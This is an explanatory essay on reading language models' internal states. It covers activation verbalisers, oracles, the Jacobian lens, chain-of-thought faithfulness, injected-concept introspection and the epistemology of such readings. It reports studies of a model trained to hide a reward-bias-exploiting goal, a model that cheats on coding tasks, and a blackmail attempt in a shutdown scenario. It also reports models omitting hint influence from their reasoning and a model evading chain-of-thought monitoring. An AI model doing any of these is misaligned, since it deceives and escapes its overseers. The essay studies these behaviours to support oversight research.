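A researcher can also edit a description, turn it back into a vector and see how it changes what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the resulting vectors to steer the model at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were muddled, such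 as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The vector may have made the word "mouse" more likely simply because the edited text contained it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but told it in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description of a single token, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty. The resulting vector increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. The model's behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

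The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but think it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output. The vector encodes the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted to it much as it would to a prompt describing the penalty.

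Both experiments are also limited because the steering vector comes from two texts that a person could write without looking at the activation. If the verbaliser's description had left out the planned rabbit, a handwritten pair might have steered the model just as well. A successful edit is therefore better evidence about the reconstructor, which turned words into a vector with the right effect, than about the verbaliser. Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 strengthens the case for the planned rabbit, because it found the same kind of planning by other methods.

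### What a description adds to the transcript

A verbaliser might do well by inferring from the activation what text the model was reading, then guessing what a sensible model would make of it. The warm start trains it to do roughly that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of this worry, that the verbaliser merely rewrites the surrounding text, as the usual objection to reading activations in natural language. Anthropic's own tests of whether the descriptions become more informative can't rule out this possibility because, as its researchers acknowledge, a language model that saw the whole input would probably do well on all of them.

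A better test uses information that the text doesn't state. The same paper applied verbalisers to twelve fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never say it. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models, yet their descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. The hints in the text may have given the word away in some cases. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models tried. Subtracting the original activations should remove much of what the text contributes. This work, from the University of Southern Denmark, also tests the method outside Anthropic.

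Descriptions of a model's activations can even give the model information about a text that it can't report after reading the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing, the second of whom also worked on the original autoencoder, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, an essayist's native language or the period of a book. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. Qwen's activations evidently contained some of it too, though Qwen couldn't use it when answering from the text.

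The descriptions are less helpful for explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a mark beside one option. The mark was on the right answer in the first 30 questions and on a wrong one in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed its mark and ran it again to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. Their scores for detecting the mark's effect from the descriptions stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method made much difference. They also report a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If that holds up, these descriptions are a poor basis for the causal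 links that Chalmers's reason logging needs.

### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. In one training example, a user asks an assistant to build its next reply around a paradox from quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and has to describe how the assistant engages the user.

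Supervision makes an oracle more direct than an autoencoder, but an oracle that learned from instructions in a prompt has to generalise to states that did not come from a prompt, such as a model's own goals. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their scores by about 10 per cent. When they asked one why an assistant had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so these results may not apply to the best oracles.

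An oracle also depends on someone thinking of the right question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly called the user Russian long before the reply began, though little in the prompt suggested this. Few people would have thought to ask an oracle about the user's nationality. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

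### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian lens outputs a list of words, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives from the model's own later layers rather than from a second language model. The method starts by working out how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect the residual stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A matrix called a Jacobian describes this by giving the effect of each number in the activation on each number in the final vector.

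In a single text, this matrix mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the use it is making of a concept at that moment. To isolate the general part, the researchers average over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

They then multiply an activation by this average and by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$:

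$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the activation most disposes the model to say, on average across contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the unembedding matrix directly. It works well in the last layers, but its output becomes hard to read in earlier ones.

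Each word also has its own direction at each layer, which allows the swaps. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers put the two directions into a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two entries in $c$. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions does not change.

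### What the lens covers

If "France" in the lens stands for France, replacing it with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent together. In tests of such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the readout. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

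The lens covers only a small part of an activation. About 25 word directions are noticeably active at a time, and together they account for less than 10 per cent of the variation. But this part strongly affects what the model can report. The researchers found vectors for concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part that word directions could express and a remainder. The expressible part contained 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the expressible part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

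The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so those directions should have some influence on reports. It is more surprising that they also influence steps the model never states. On 90 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping the expressible part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent. The share of variance that a reading captures is therefore a poor guide to how much the reading matters. Natural language autoencoders fail to reconstruct 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, and that part could likewise contain the state an overseer is looking for.

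A word can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. "Spanish" had been in the readout for both of the tasks they tested, but the swap affected only one. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

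In another experiment, the lens missed information that the model was using. The model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long the line was. Someone relying on the lens during the first task would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length. The paper warns that a misaligned behaviour could escape notice in the same way once training had made it routine.

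### A belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know whether descriptions that mention a test show that the model believes it is in one. They had no record of the model's beliefs to compare the descriptions with, so they changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of Claude Opus 4.6's reply. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

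In ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, this method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its replies. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound, also lowered it. Across eleven evaluations, the realistic versions never raised the rate, though several of the decreases were small enough to be noise.

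The percentages themselves mean little. If each description had a chance of one in 1,000 of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the proportion of transcripts flagged in error would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 per cent. Describing 500 tokens instead of 50 would raise it to 39 per cent. The researchers accordingly recommend using the measure to compare conditions, and not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

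Šekrst and Geld object that the state might represent something else that differs between tests and ordinary use, such as artificial wording or a benchmark's format. The state would then respond to all three changes in the same way. The realistic chemistry question illustrates their point, because rewriting it removed both the exam format and the reason to suspect an exam. A fairer test would keep the exam format and give the model good evidence that the request was genuine.

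The Jacobian lens provides a different kind of evidence, because researchers can remove a state and see how the model's behaviour changes. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an office assistant who learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's readout while the model was still reading the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of replies in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Removing the state would be less likely to affect blackmail if the state registered only the prompt's format. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, so its suspicion explains only part of its good behaviour.

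### Models with planted faults

Researchers can check a reading more directly if they put the state in the model themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal from Marks and colleagues' experiment. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

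An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. When the agent could use the autoencoder and talk to the model, it could succeed without seeing any training data, which it could not reliably do with earlier tools. The autoencoder also raised the success rate when the agent could search the full training data. The autoencoder made no difference when the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, because a simple search turned up the invented study almost at once. The autoencoder also did not help the agent find significantly more of the individual biases.

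It is less certain that the agent was reading the model's activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already been trained on the invented study. It could have mentioned reward-model bias from its own weights, even where the activation carried no such information. An auditor might not mind, since they learn the secret either way, but a thought log built from these descriptions could attribute thoughts to the wrong moments. The secret-word experiments are better evidence that verbalisers read activations, because those verbalisers had never learned the word.

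The choice of layer mattered too. When the autoencoder was trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, the usual place, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The researchers succeeded with an earlier layer, where previous work had found the relevant feature. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have such work to guide the choice of layer.

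The Jacobian lens detected the same planted goal. "Reward" and "bias" were among its top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even to neutral requests such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither word appeared in the list for a comparison model. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and most of the others on the list were unremarkable, such as "assistant" and "chat".

They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared as the model began its reply, while a normal model showed almost none of them. But the words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The lens may therefore have detected the model's association of such requests with cheating rather than an intention to cheat.

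### What each tool can miss or invent

| Tool | What it can miss | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | States at other layers or undescribed tokens, and any that the verbaliser can't put into words | Details of the text, and reasons for the model's behaviour |
| Activation oracle | Anything that nobody asks about | An answer that the question suggests |
| Jacobian lens | Concepts without a one-token name, most content in the first third of the layers, and routine processing | Nothing by itself, but readers may invent a connection between the words |

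The lens applies the same fixed matrix to every activation at a given layer, so it can't make up a story, but its readouts can still mislead. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout also contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". These words seem to represent a common theme, so a log that recorded each as a separate thought would be wrong. The lens also shows "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, as two separate words that the reader has to join. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead builds directions for whole phrases, and checks them by swapping activations to see whether the ranking of phrases changes. But even a list of phrases doesn't show how they relate, and at some positions the lens produces words that the researchers can't interpret.

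The computation required also affects what overseers will see. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. In the Opus 4.6 version of the blackmail test, the 50 sampled descriptions revealed evaluation awareness less often than the model's own replies did, apparently because the sample usually missed the short passage where the subject came up. The lens needs only one matrix per layer and can run on every token, so overseers could use it to choose which positions to describe in full.

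## Whether a model's own words track its internal states

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers read this chain of thought more often than any other record of what a model is doing, because it is in ordinary language, fits in a text log and requires no access to activations. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has said monitoring the chain of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

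A chain of thought can misstate the cause of an answer or omit it. Suppose that the bank applicant in the earlier example was rejected partly because of her ethnic group. If the model writes that her income is too low, when her income made no difference, it misstates the cause. If it writes that her debts are too high, and the debts did count, its statement is true but omits the cause that matters most to the bank.

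*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning that produced the answer. Overseers often need only a weaker property, monitorability. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can tell from it when the model is doing something that matters for safety, even if it describes the rest of the computation poorly.

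### Planted hints

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so they test its explanations by adding a known influence to the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with cues such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's chain of thought acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including answers that the user seemed to favour and clues in metadata. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to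 exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 of the answers. The rate at which models disclosed this influence ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers.

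These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model that doesn't mention a hint also hasn't necessarily concealed it, since the hint may have affected the answer through a pathway that the model's later writing doesn't draw on. Still, the experiments show that a chain of thought can look complete without including what changed the answer.

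### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Hint experiments test the chain of thought where a model can most easily do without it, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning. A model can also leave a short intermediate step unwritten, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it got from webs to eight legs without writing "spider". Long calculations are different because information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers while a model computes a token. A result from the top layers can reach the bottom ones only as a token that the model writes and then reads. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write some of them down.

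Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models depended on their written reasoning by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes. If an answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably didn't need the text to reach it. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues as evidence that explanations may be more faithful when a task requires reasoning.

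Even when a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning can still mislead a reader. Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can encode reasoning in text that people can't interpret. A model that has to write down the steps of a plan can also leave out why it is pursuing the plan.

A model's design also affects how much it can compute without writing anything out. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more computation per token. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used this design in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

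When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra evaded monitoring in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that it had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, though such reasoning is hard to find. It suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the distinction between necessary and optional writing. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

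### When a self-report counts as introspection

Overseers can also ask a model about its internal states, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model examined itself. A model may accurately describe itself as a transformer just because its developers trained it to. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) therefore counts a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

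Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They think the model was almost certainly imitating human writers, so its account doesn't qualify as introspection.

In their other example, Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model whether its temperature setting, which controls randomness, was high or low. In one run at a low temperature, the model noted that its recent answers had been consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that the setting was low. Here the temperature did affect the report, because it had shaped the wording of the earlier answers and that wording led to the model's conclusion. Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal case of introspection.

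*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that the condition is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and later shows them the thermometer. The patient can then correctly report a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but the patient knows about it only from reading the thermometer.

They also found that a prompt's wording could easily skew models' reports of their own temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperatures no better than those of other models, and no better than chance.

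Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as privileged access. A model has this access if it learns about its own states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People seem to have privileged access to it because they don't need to observe their own behaviour to know that they are hungry.

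Barez and colleagues define the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a suitably prompted language model can access internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Temperature is a poor test of this because it acts only after the network has computed its scores, so the network's only evidence of it is the chosen tokens, which anyone can read.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But the researchers had trained the first model for the task, and it might have succeeded by simulating its own response. Tools that put activations into words also tend to work better when they start as copies of the model under study. However, Li and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that common tests of such tools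 can be passed without access to the model's internals. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

### Injecting a concept

A stricter test needs a state that the researcher knows about and that the text doesn't reveal. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states by steering. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activation $h$ after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words:

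$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}$$

He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials. He added the vector and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a thought, named the right concept and claimed to have noticed the thought before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes replies in which the model mentions bread and then infers the injected thought from its own words, as the Gemini model inferred its temperature from its own text.

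Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

With these error rates, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects a fifth of them, a yes raises the probability of an injection from 50 to at least 87 per cent, while a no lowers it only to about 45 per cent.

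In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense in a reply by Opus 4.1. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to activations from before the reply, the model called the word intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as an introspective report should, but the claim that it had intended the word was false because Lindsey had chosen it.

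### What the models detect

Later experiments also found that models can detect injections, but cast doubt on whether they know what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess.

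If the models had partly recognised the concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to the right answers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. Some of the detections are also doubtful. In 29 per cent of trials at one setting, the altered Qwen model claimed to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

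*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains how the detection works in Gemma3-27B, another open-weight model. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress later-layer "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

The model's default denial that it notices anything comes from training. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the finished model, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial may therefore reflect a trained habit more than the state of its activations.

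Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect interventions at all. In Lindsey's experiment, injected trials are also unusual, so a model that noticed only that something was odd would do equally well. The researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but injected nothing into its activations. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injection on these trials. Even when the researchers offered manipulation by text as an answer, the models could not tell the two kinds of trial apart.

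Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own representations. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually large. The activation would cause an accurate report, but the rule would not represent the activation as an internal state. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate such higher-order representations.

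An overseer may not care whether an alarm meets this standard. The more serious difficulty is that an alarm for unusual activity doesn't track content, because it responds the same way to bread and to justice. It could also miss the states that overseers most want to know about, since a goal that a model acquired in training would be a normal part of its activity. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a moderate overlap between the components that report researchers' interventions and those that report signals arising in the model itself. This is some evidence that the same components do both, but the signals were low-level ones, not beliefs or goals.

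### Checking a self-report

Barez and colleagues recommend testing self-reports against independent evidence. If the bank's model explains that it rejected the applicant because of her debts, researchers can change its representation of the debts and see whether the decision changes. They can also check whether a probe or another tool finds a representation of the debts where the explanation implies there is one. They can repeat and rephrase the question. Finally, they can compare the model's stated confidence with how often such explanations are right.

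Of these checks, the intervention comes closest to testing the cause. Consistency is weaker evidence, since a model can repeat a trained falsehood in any wording. Inconsistency is more informative because it shows that the wording affects the report. For example, in *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-70B's accuracy at detecting injections fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent when the prompt included a document about introspection. The same kind of document raised Qwen-32B's accuracy.

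An intervention can confirm the reason a model gives and still miss one it left out. Changing an applicant's debts might reverse the bank's decision even if changing the applicant's ethnic group would reverse it too. Researchers therefore have to identify and test causes that the model didn't mention.

Training can make models' self-reports more accurate. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models learned to disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy. As with other tests on planted goals, though, the skill may not carry over to goals that nobody planted.

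Self-reports are useful mainly because anyone can ask for one. A customer or auditor with only a chat window can ask a follow-up question and pass a suspicious answer to someone with access to the activations. Barez and colleagues recommend self-reports for this kind of triage and for suggesting hypotheses. They reject them as evidence that a model has no hidden objective or deceptive reasoning, and advise particular caution when a model has a strong incentive to mislead. A developer who can record the activations has less need for the model's privileged access to its own states, because the recording includes any state the model could consult. The model's answer may still suggest where to look.

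## Whether a causal connection to internal states amounts to knowledge of them

A developer who reads a log and correctly concludes that a model was representing a spider may still not know it, because people can be right by luck. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that even good evidence doesn't rule out being right by luck. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is and picked the city at random. Jones's Ford is rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith has good evidence for a true belief, but he doesn't know that it is true.

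Alvin Goldman proposed in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) that someone knows an empirical fact if and only if the fact has an appropriate causal connection with their belief in it. Perception and memory supply such connections, and inference sometimes does. In Edmund Gettier's example, Smith has misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Brown happens to be in Barcelona, which makes the belief true but did not cause it, so on Goldman's theory Smith lacks knowledge. He would have known if he had formed the belief by reading a letter from Brown postmarked in Barcelona. The theory looks promising for developers, who have causal access to every activation in a model.

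### From the activation to its content

Goldman uses the example of a volcano to argue that knowing a fact by inference requires a causal connection to it. A woman sees solidified lava around the countryside and infers that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from that eruption, she knows it happened. But suppose someone cleared all the lava away, and a century later a man who had never heard of the eruption put down new lava to make it look as if there had been one. She would reach the same true conclusion from the same evidence, but she wouldn't know the eruption happened, because it played no part in causing her belief.

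For a developer with an activation log, the chain looks like this, where solid arrows are causes and the dashed arrow is an inference:

$$\text{activation} \rightarrow \text{log entry} \rightarrow \text{belief about the numbers} \dashrightarrow \text{belief about their content}$$

The steps shown by solid arrows are reliable. Computers copy numbers to a disk very dependably, and rerunning a model from its tokens introduces only small rounding differences, so the developer can know roughly what values the activation had. But even if the log is perfect, the developer may be wrong about what those values represent.

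Goldman sets two conditions on such inferences. The evidence has to support the conclusion very strongly, so a lucky guess is not enough. The person also has to reconstruct the important links in the causal chain correctly. In his example, a reporter sees something happen, but the newspaper prints his story with a stray "not" that reverses its meaning. A reader overlooks the "not" and so believes the truth. The event caused her belief through the reporter and the newspaper, but she doesn't know that it happened, because she wrongly thinks the paper printed what the reporter wrote.

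A probe could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose a probe labelled "spider" really responds to the number eight. The model represents a spider and works out that it has eight legs, and the probe responds. The developer correctly concludes that the model represented a spider, and the spider representation did cause the reading. But she has misunderstood what the probe responds to, which would have given the same reading for an octopus.

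Goldman doesn't require her to reconstruct every detail, and admits that it is hard to say in general which causal links are important. She doesn't need to know how the disk works, but she surely needs to know what the probe responds to. If several interpretations of an activation pass all the same tests, as happened with the XOR networks, the evidence may not support any one of them strongly enough.

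A mistaken assumption doesn't always prevent knowledge. Goldman imagines someone who relies on 17 background assumptions, one of which is false. If the other 16 are enough to support the conclusion, the person still knows it. Similarly, a developer who bases a label on a probe, a swap experiment and the texts that activate a direction can still know the label is correct despite being wrong about the probe, if the other evidence is strong enough.

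Old labels are riskier because they may be correct only by coincidence. Goldman takes an example from a 1964 article by John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat, in which Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford because a friend told him so yesterday. Jones has since sold that Ford, but an hour later he won another in a raffle, so Smith is still right by coincidence. A developer would be in the same position if she applied a label from one model to another trained from scratch, and the same direction happened to have the same content in both. A fine-tuned copy is different because a direction can keep its content when training changes it little, and the old model's state is then part of the cause of the new model's state.

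### When the maker's intention is the connection

For Goldman, a person can know a fact that didn't cause their belief if something else caused both the fact and the belief. Suppose a man intends to go downtown on Monday and tells a friend so on Sunday. His intention causes both the friend's belief and the trip, so the friend knows on Sunday that he will go. But if the man changes his mind and kidnappers then force him to go downtown, the friend was right but didn't know, because the intention didn't cause the trip.

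A programmer who assigns a variable fits this pattern well. She decides that a number called "attempts left" will start at three and fall by one after each wrong password. Her decision causes both the number's role in the program and her belief about what the number stands for, so she doesn't have to run the program and study the number to find out.

A developer who sets a training objective mostly doesn't gain knowledge of the internal representations it helps produce. Her decision to train a network to predict text is among the causes of the direction that represents spiders in the network, but it doesn't give her any belief about which direction that will be. The decision does give her knowledge of other facts, such as what the training rewarded.

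Developers can sometimes predict what a network will represent. A developer who trains a network on Othello moves might infer that it will represent the board, because the legal moves depend on the board. The plan for the training would then be a common cause of the representation and the developer's belief about it. But the inference needs strong support, and the details can easily be wrong. For example, Li and colleagues labelled the discs black and white, but a linear probe worked only once Nanda and colleagues labelled them "mine" and "yours".

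Researchers who plant a goal in a model are more like the programmer, since they intend a particular result. But the kidnapping example still applies to them. If an earlier stage of training had already given the model the state they wanted, and their own training added nothing, they would be right about the state without having produced it.

A common cause also complicates the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. The verbaliser may have mentioned reward-model bias because it shared the model's training. If so, an auditor who thought the verbaliser had found the information in a particular activation would be wrong about the causal chain.

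### Maker's knowledge

The idea that makers have special knowledge of what they make is much older than computers. The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable, so we fully know only what we have made. In his view, we can prove theorems in geometry because we construct its figures, but only God fully understands nature, because God made it. Vico later extended the idea to history, arguing that people can hope to understand laws and institutions because people made them.

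The programmer's variable is the best case for this view. She designed the number to stand for the remaining attempts, so she doesn't need to discover what it means. Everyone else has to work it out from the program or take her word for it.

Vico's idea also partly applies to language models. He thought experiments give us some understanding of nature because in them we make something that resembles nature's work. Developers can go further, because they can remake a network with one thing changed. They can train an Othello network under different rules, or leave a set of documents out of a model's training to see whether a particular state still develops.

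The usual reply is that language models are grown, not built. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott explains the comparison with a garden. A gardener chooses the soil, seeds and amount of water but doesn't control the growth itself. Similarly, engineers choose the data, objective and architecture, but usually not the representations a model develops. Trott also imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and that turns out to have learned to drive. Its builders made every cog but don't know which ones make it go forwards.

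The reply is right that making a network doesn't by itself tell anyone what its activations represent. But Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor that models are grown, partly because it doesn't specify what people fail to understand. Developers know the exact arithmetic of a model, while no gardener knows anything close to everything that happens in a plant. The metaphor also doesn't show that developers can't find out the rest, since botanists know a great deal about plants that nobody designed. If models are grown, developers can't rely on having written the code to know what it represents, as programmers can, and have to investigate as other scientists do.

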